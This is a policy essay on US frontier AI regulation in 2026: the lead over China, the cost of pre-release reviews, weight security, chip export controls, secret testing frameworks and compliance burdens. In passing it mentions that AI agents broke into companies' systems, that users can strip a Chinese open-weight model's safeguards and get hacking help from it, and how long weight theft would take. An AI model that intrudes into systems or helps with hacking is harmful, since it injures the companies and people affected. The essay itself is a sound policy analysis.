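The gap in percentages can shrink while the gap in months stays large, because the percentage gap depends on which tests are used. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96% right and DeepSeek's model got 90%, which is about 6% lower. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, they scored 78% and 44%, and DeepSeek's score was about 44% lower. Strong models all score near the top of older tests, so averaging those tests makes any lead look small.

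Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that by late November Chinese models were at risk of falling as much as nine months behind, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stresses instead that China has dozens of strong developers, while America has three leaders. Eight months is a reasonable working estimate of America's lead, but the lead could be considerably shorter for some abilities.

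The difference in computing power is clearer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on, as the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

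Even so, that one site could train a frontier model. If each of the 81,000 chips performed 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier example, the site would pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take five weeks. China's shortage of chips limits how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve, but it doesn't prevent them from training a dangerous model.

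Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials look mainly for forbidden political content, and the rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A September 2025 framework from Chinese authorities discusses weapons and loss of control but isn't binding. China's experience suggests that a country can require checks before release and still progress quickly, though checking a chatbot's political answers is much easier than checking whether it could help make a pathogen.

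### What a 30-day review would cost

Suppose the lead is eight months and both countries otherwise progress at the same speed. The table shows how much of the lead remains after a series of 30-day reviews, depending on what the developer can do during them.

| During the review | Lead after 1 release | After 3 releases | After 8 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is still preparing the model for release | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
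| The finished model waits, but work on the next one continues | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Work on the next model stops | 7 months | 5 months | None |

A review doesn't delay a model's release if officials test the model when it is nearly finished, while the company completes its own safety tests and sets up the computers to run it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) already advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If the company instead holds a finished model during the review while it develops the next one, every release comes a month late, but the delays don't accumulate.

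Review delays accumulate only if each review holds up work on the next model. If it does, a company that released a model every four months would lose its whole lead in less than three years. The rejected May draft of the June order allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If development stopped for 90 days each time, three reviews would use up the lead.

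The administration's own testing framework may have this problem. Press reports cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describe a 30-day review during which the company restricts its employees' access to the model. The restriction would prevent a developer from using an unexamined model internally, but it would also slow research if engineers need that model to build its successor. A law could let engineers keep using the model under monitoring and cut off access only if testers found a serious danger.

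Each month of lead is worth more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks about 4.7 times as long as its rival can. With a seven-month lead, that falls to about 3.8 times. But delaying an American release also delays Chinese developers who train their models on its outputs, so the lead may shrink by less than the length of the review.

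The competition argument is therefore weak against a short review that overlaps with other work, and much stronger against a limit on computing power for research. Such a limit slows development for as long as it lasts, which would benefit China unless China accepted a similar limit.

### Duties that protect security directly

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fit in a one-terabyte file. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the file in a little over two hours. A Chinese developer that obtained it would gain the entire eight-month lead, far more than it could gain from any single review. If the model's developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines storing the weights at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving the company a much better chance of noticing.

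*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. California's SB 53 lets developers decide how to protect their model weights. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders when a developer shares a model with the government but doesn't require the developer to guard the weights at any other time.

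Congress could set a minimum level of security for the most capable models and have government hackers test it. Developers would have trouble arguing that this helps China. If developers also reported thefts promptly, officials could warn banks and hospitals that someone now has a model without safeguards.

Testing for dangerous abilities is the other duty that protects security directly. The June order covers only hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. A model poor at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify, so a statute should include biological tests.

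American tests can't control foreign models, which seriously limits what domestic accountability can achieve. A criminal refused by an American model may download a Chinese one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, would help users develop hacking tools and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. Users who run it on their own computers can also get around the safeguards it does have.

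But it also makes the American tests more useful. If Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind, a dangerous ability that testers find in an American model today may be free to download within a year. Software companies and public health agencies could use that time to prepare, but only if the testers' findings were shared with them.

Testing creates its own security risk, since each evaluator with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Evaluators can usually work on the developer's computers instead. If the model has to leave those computers, it is sensible to require a high-security environment and a log of everyone who uses the model, as the reported framework does.

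### What chip controls can do

Limits on chip exports can slow a developer in Beijing, which a domestic safety law can't do. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production of AI chips by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

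Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, which gives the United States some influence over how fast they progress.

It could easily give that influence away. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 data centers like the one in Inner Mongolia. A legislator concerned mainly about China should worry more about sales on that scale than about a 30-day review.

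Chip controls have limits too. They affect how much computing power a country has, but not what its developers do with it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to develop cheaper open-source models, according to DW (2026), and no government can recall those models. Chip controls can't make American developers protect their weights or report break-ins, so Congress needs domestic rules as well.

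### Checking tests that are secret

Some secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models to pass a test if they knew the questions, and a detailed list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. The June order therefore classifies the benchmark. But Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the testing framework, points out that the order doesn't call for classifying the framework itself. The framework covers matters such as the review period and the choice of "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

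The administration has withheld the framework anyway. Officials finished it around August 1 and reviewed it with selected companies three days later, while other companies and allied governments had to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One White House official said that just because documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's brief.

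Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the government claimed that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page framework, dated July 31, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

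The government argued, in part, that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later. The government has a better case for withholding the messages about partners, which it says draw on companies' confidential customer lists.

Members of Congress have more power than a nonprofit to get these records, but only if they control a committee. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas from January, although the White House could resist them in court for months.

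A judge can make the government justify each redaction and can read the records in private. In a 2025 case, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a federal court ruled that vague statements about intelligence methods were not enough to justify withholding documents. But in such a case, the court decides only whether the secrecy is lawful, not whether the tests are any good. A developer appealing a blocking order couldn't rebut a classified test result it hadn't seen, so a statute should let its lawyers obtain security clearances.

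The public can read what companies choose to publish about their models, but it can't tell which models the government reviewed or what officials found. Congress has three main ways to improve on this.

| Option | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefings for congressional committees | The framework, test results and disputed decisions | Members can't tell voters what they learned |
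| Outside auditors with security clearances | Whether the tests are sound and officials apply them consistently | The auditors may depend on the agency they check |
| Public summaries | Overall results and how long reviews take | Officials decide what to leave out |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) supports using auditors with security clearances because the NSA director now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't take money from developers. Those centers depend on the Pentagon, so to check the Pentagon itself, Congress could use the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and hire technical experts to assist it.

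CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a public summary can be informative without revealing the test tasks. It includes scores, margins of error and an explanation of the method, but keeps the PortBench tasks private. A statute could require a similar summary for each American model the government reviews, leaving out details that would help attackers. It could also require yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and delayed, and published criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the federation recommends too.

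### The government as customer

The agencies that judge frontier models also want to use them. The NSA director decides which models the June order covers, and the NSA is part of the Department of War, which buys AI for military use. A department whose staff rely on a model has a reason to overlook its dangers, because blocking the model would take it away from them. The department could also use its power over a company's products to win better contract terms.

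Anthropic's dispute with the department shows why the second possibility worries people. The company supplied Claude to the military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) calls the designation retaliation for the company's "red lines".

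The military can reasonably argue that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how it operates. It could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. Instead, it called the supplier a security risk, a much stronger step that gave other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing the department's requests.

By June, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, one department had penalized the company for keeping restrictions on its model, and another had penalized it because users could get around them. The two decisions may have been unconnected, but a company that sells to the government and needs its permission to release products can't be sure of that, and neither can anyone else while the reasons remain secret.

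As a customer, the government can require strong protection of model weights and prompt reporting of incidents in its contracts, without waiting for a new law. But those conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and officials may waive them for a model they badly need.

Congress could reduce the conflict by giving decisions about release to an office that doesn't buy AI, and by barring that office from considering a company's government contracts or its limits on military use. The NSA could still run the hacking tests, since few other agencies can match its expertise. An inspector general could check whether anyone involved in buying AI had tried to influence a decision.

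## Keeping the cost to industry and newcomers low

Guarding model weights, hiring auditors and waiting for reviews all cost money, and a new company has less revenue to pay for them than Google does. The cost of rules for frontier models has five parts: staff time and paperwork, audits, delayed releases, legal risk, and investment that goes elsewhere. Most published estimates cover staff time and paperwork, which is probably the smallest part.

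### What the published estimates measure

In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this would be 333 hours each for 15 companies. If only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that its estimate was much too low.

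Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and make their own estimates. He used a similar method for New York's bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). That version required outside audits, which New York later dropped, so complying with the enacted law should take less time.

| Rule | Who made the estimate, and how | Result |
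|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security, for up to 15 companies | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| The same rule | Rinehart, using three chatbots | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Rinehart, using several chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Consultants for the European Commission in 2021, adding up the cost of each task | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system |
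| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Center for Data Innovation, extrapolating from the consultants' figures | €31 billion over five years for the whole economy |

The chatbots had no records of actual compliance costs, and Rinehart offers their figures only as a "gut check". Official estimates can also be badly wrong. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review he cites found one federal estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

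Neither European figure covers frontier models, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The €31 billion figure is also disputed. It relied on an estimate that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that worked on the original study, replied that this estimate applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

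The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. Neither California nor Congress seems to have published an estimate of what developers would pay under SB 53 or the 2026 federal bills.

At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest RAISE estimate comes to $562,000, which is less than five minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The enacted law also spares companies some duplicate work. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer that includes the required facts in the system card it publishes with a model has complied.

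### Audits, delays and legal risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardized outside audits exist. Nobody can therefore give a reliable price for a frontier audit yet, but the staffing assumptions used earlier give a rough idea. Four people testing a model for three weeks, at $300,000 a year each, would come to about $80,000 before computing costs. A developer that released 12 versions a year would pay about $1 million for testing. Six auditors working on its plans and records all year would cost another $1.8 million. The company's own staff time would add $600,000, and lawyers, computing and secure access for the auditors would add $1.6 million, for a total of about $5 million a year. These figures are illustrative, and an audit could cost several times as much.

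An audit should cost less if it checks only whether a company follows its own plan. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses reviews of this kind.

A delay can cost far more than an audit. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%. At the company's latest quarterly revenue rate, holding the finished model back for 30 days would cost it about $278 million, more than 50 times the $5 million above. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend another $10 million during the same delay. A review that overlaps with the company's own testing avoids most of this cost, so legislators who want to help the industry should make the timing of reviews a higher priority than shortening forms.

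Legal risk is harder to count because part of it isn't a cost to society. If a model does $12 million of damage and its developer compensates the victim, the loss moves from the victim to the developer. LawAI similarly says that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause. The added costs to society are lawyers' fees and useful products that a company doesn't release because it can't predict what a court will decide.

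Overlapping duties add to that uncertainty. Rinehart objected that the original RAISE bill required an independent audit and also held developers to a separate standard of reasonable risk. He argued that a thorough audit should already have identified any unreasonable risk. The objection has some force, but auditors can miss things, and a developer that knows about a danger its auditor overlooked should still have to act. A statute could treat a clean audit as strong evidence of reasonable care unless the developer withheld information from the auditor.

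### Why the same burden is heavier for a small company

Much of the $5 million is a fixed cost. A developer with ten times the customers doesn't need ten times as many safety plans or auditors.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's latest quarterly rate) | 0.007% |

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for financial audits, small American companies also paid more relative to their revenue than large ones. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

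Revenue thresholds exempt most small developers from the heavier duties. Even without them, a company with $20 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have investors' money to draw on. Those investors would already have paid about $56 million for a single training run, at the chip prices assumed earlier. The $5 million safety bill would add 9% to the cost of that run, which is a real disadvantage but less daunting than the 25% of revenue it represents.

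An investor's revenue can also push a start-up over the threshold. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that affiliates may include major investors. Counting an investor's revenue is sensible if the investor controls the start-up and could pay for its compliance, but it would be harsh if a large company's minority stake made the start-up "large" without giving it any more money.

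Rules for companies that use AI can cost far more in total than rules for frontier developers, because there are so many more companies that use AI. Economists working for California estimated that new privacy rules, including some on automated decisions, would cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year. Those rules could affect more than 52,000 businesses in the state. Frontier reporting would cost the whole industry $1 million, assuming 5,000 hours of work at $200 an hour. The two sets of rules do different things, but the comparison supports the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that relying too much on rules for AI users spreads the burden to firms throughout the economy.

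### Investment after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence that regulation can drive investment away comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American trend, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average deal raised 39.6% less.

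Comparing two regions removes the effects of changes that hit both, such as a worldwide fall in technology shares, but not of changes that hit only one, such as an unusually good year for American start-ups. The study also covered only a few months after the law took effect, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply it.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been neglected or have mishandled personal data. But the fall in new apps matters more to anyone worried about newcomers, because nobody can tell which of the missing apps would have succeeded.

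The GDPR may also have helped large suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors just after the law took effect, and that the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to drop the smaller vendors and keep Google.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a frontier law, because the GDPR covers almost any organization that handles personal data, including a two-person start-up on its first day, whereas the strictest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would fall on about five companies. The GDPR's more relevant lesson is that investors may avoid a young developer if they can't tell what a regulator will demand of it as it grows, and that cautious customers may prefer a supplier with a large compliance department. Both problems would be worse under a vague duty of care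 than under a short list of specific requirements. But investors also face uncertainty without a new law, and American Action Forum cites the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as an example.

### Growth under strict safety rules

Commercial aviation grew under some of the strictest safety rules of any industry. Airlines worldwide carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. The risk of dying on a flight also fell, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024).

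These figures have no comparison group, because no country had a large airline industry without safety rules. Passengers' incomes also rose, aircraft improved, and tickets became cheaper, partly because governments stopped controlling fares. The figures show that an industry can grow quickly while its most dangerous products need official approval, but not how much faster or slower it would have grown without that requirement.

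Aviation is a less encouraging example for newcomers. Passenger numbers multiplied, but Boeing and Airbus came to make nearly all large airliners. Certification is only part of the reason, since developing an airliner costs billions of dollars anyway, as does training a series of frontier models. Aviation regulators also know much better what to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so an AI regulator could delay products as long as aircraft certification does and improve safety less.

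Drug regulation shows how requiring approval can reduce the number of new products. In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a drug worked before they sold it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the number of new drugs with the number predicted from earlier market conditions and found a drop of more than half. The decline had started before the law, so he may have attributed too much of it to the new requirement. Still, his result is a warning about licensing in particular, because companies could not sell a drug until officials approved it.

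### What the revenue of 2026 can't show

AI companies prospered during SB 53's first year, which supporters of regulation can cite as evidence that the law did not cripple the industry. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing.

A small cost would not show up in revenue figures. If SB 53 had reduced Anthropic's revenue by 5%, the company would have earned $17.9 billion without the law, but a difference of that size could just as easily have come from a better model or more chips. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to compare the developers it covers with similar ones it doesn't, and there are hardly any.

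SB 53 also required little that the large developers weren't already doing, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. A year of growth under a disclosure law is therefore almost no evidence of how companies would fare under licensing or a limit on computing power. People worried about newcomers fear that would-be competitors will give up before they begin, and the largest developer's revenue is no evidence of whether any did.

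### Whether safety rules increase adoption

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that regulation can offset its cost by increasing trust in AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The committee says people and businesses won't adopt AI widely enough to get the full benefit unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

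The £38 billion is an upper estimate of the benefit of AI, so legislators shouldn't count it as a benefit of regulation. Safety rules would produce some of it only if distrust is keeping people from using AI and the rules reduce that distrust.

Distrust of AI is common, but people often use technology they don't trust. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74% of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted safety guardrails. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it. Anthropic's revenue also multiplied in the year when agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

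Businesses may have different reasons for not using AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) examined a US Census Bureau survey and found that firms with no plans to use AI most often said it didn't apply to their business. A safety law would do little to persuade those firms. The survey is more than two years old, though, and firms may worry more about safety now that AI agents can act on their systems.

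Some evidence from outside AI supports the committee. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Cities in the county made the cards mandatory at different times, which Jin and Leslie (2003) used to study their effect in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They found that customers became more responsive to a restaurant's hygiene and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. A public check can therefore change what people buy and improve safety.

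But those customers saw a simple grade from a public inspector. Under most proposals in Congress, customers would see at most a redacted summary. The trust argument is most plausible for buyers such as hospitals and banks, which have to justify their choice of supplier to someone else and could cite an independent report. Greater trust among the general public is still mostly a hope. A legislator who wants this benefit should require evaluators to publish results that customers can compare, and should judge the law on the harm it prevents, without counting on extra adoption.

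### Open-weight developers

Approval and liability rules are hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so an evaluator has only one chance to assess the model and must consider what it could do after strangers retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Nobody can test every possible alteration, so a developer required to prove that its published model would remain safe might never be able to, even if the model was harmless.

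Strict liability could also discourage developers from publishing model weights, since a developer that charges nothing for a model has no sales revenue to cover the damage. Others would then lose the benefits of open weights, which allow researchers to examine a model's internal workings and hospitals to run it without sending patient records to another company.

Critics of the SAFE AI Act draft can object to both its tests before release and its emergency power to halt a model. If a publisher faced penalties for failing to halt copies it doesn't control, it could avoid that risk only by not publishing. Even the threat of an order could deter businesses from building on free models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument in 2024, writing that the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 would make programmers hesitate to build on software that might be switched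 off.

The sponsors haven't answered this directly. Rep. Sara Jacobs's statement accompanying the bill's outline promises due process and describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but it doesn't mention open-weight models. In the same statement, Celeste Maloy says companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". That is a good argument for testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. Don Beyer, the third sponsor, said they were still seeking advice on the text, so developers who publish weights had a chance to ask for clearer terms.

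Foreign competition strengthens the publishers' case. The British committee expects cheap, easily available Chinese open-weight models to spread quickly. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points out that New York has no practical way to make a Chinese developer with no American presence comply. A strict American rule might therefore shift users to Chinese models without making dangerous models harder to find. This argument is much weaker for an American model that is well ahead of every free alternative. If Chinese developers trail by about eight months, keeping that model's weights private could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly that long.

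The easiest way for Congress to help developers who publish their models' weights is to limit shutdown duties to copies the developer controls, as the final version of SB 1047 did. This would give up almost no safety, because the developer can't shut down the other copies.

The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. An American law could similarly spare small publishers from routine reports while still requiring the tests for dangerous abilities. Businesses that adapt these publishers' models would then know less about how the developer made them.

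A broader exemption would let developers publish any model that is no more dangerous than those already freely available. This would prevent American rules from banning something that anyone can download from a Chinese company. But it would let the least careful publisher in the world set the American standard, and each more dangerous release would raise the level of danger the law allowed. To limit this, Congress could deny the exemption to models that give serious help with biological weapons, even if similar models are already available.

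A developer could also sell access to a model for six months before publishing its weights. Evaluators would get evidence from real use, and software companies could fix the weaknesses the model found before criminals could run it privately. Publishers would object that researchers and small companies would always be half a year behind. The delay also wouldn't make a dangerous model safe to publish, so officials would still have to decide whether some models should be published at all.

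### Design choices that lower the cost

Every saving for developers in the table gives up some protection, though some give up much less than others.

| Design choice | What it saves | What safety it may give up |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline for reviews, after which release is allowed | Lost sales and uncertainty | Officials who fall behind may let an unexamined model through |
| One filing accepted by several governments | Duplicate reports and legal advice | Every government may miss what one weak form leaves out |
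| Publicly funded testing | Audit fees, especially for newcomers | Budget cuts could stop the testing |
| Phased duties | Setup costs and competition for scarce auditors | Models operate unchecked in the meantime |
| Accepting documents that companies already publish | Rewriting | Companies can file thin documents |

A single filing is the easiest measure to support. New York's financial regulator can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*, and California has a similar provision. The saving would be modest. If a company reported 20 incidents a year to three governments, and each duplicate took 10 hours, one shared filing would save 400 hours, or about $80,000. The shared form should cover everything the strictest government requires and go to all the governments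 at once, so that an office with a particular interest in the incident, such as a state police force, doesn't have to wait for another office to forward it.

Publicly funded testing would do more for newcomers. At $80,000 a test, 12 tests a year for each of five new developers would cost the government less than $5 million a year, excluding computing. The government could charge established companies a fee to cover this. Newcomers would still have to fix whatever the tests found, and the agency would need enough staff to keep them from waiting behind larger companies.

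In California, according to National Law Review, a group of experts must deliver a plan by January 1, 2027, for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to powerful machines. The cluster is unlikely to be large enough to train a frontier model, but outside researchers could use it to test one.

Phasing in a duty makes sense when it depends on methods or people that don't exist yet. Khan criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework on these grounds. Its evaluations, comparable public reports and audits all rely on methods that researchers haven't developed yet, so it makes little sense to start them all at once. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a similar reason for delaying SB 53's audits until 2030. The delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. But legislators later dropped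 the requirement, and auditors have little reason to train staff for a market that may never open.

A better schedule would start with the duties that need no new science. Developers already know how to report a break-in or restrict access to their weights, so those rules could apply within weeks. Compliance audits could follow once the government had licensed a few auditors, and judgments about whether a plan was good enough could come last. Each stage should have a fixed date and a fallback, such as government testers if private auditors aren't ready. New companies could get an extra year for paperwork but not for reporting a theft, because a model stolen from a small company is as dangerous as one stolen from a large one.

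Accepting companies' existing documents saves little money and can leave the government with much less information. Bullock writes that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its precautions only in general terms and fell well below what its competitors usually provide. The law gave California no realistic way to demand more. Congress could let companies use their own format but set a minimum standard for the content, including the results of specific tests. A company that had already run the tests could add the results to its system card in a few hours.
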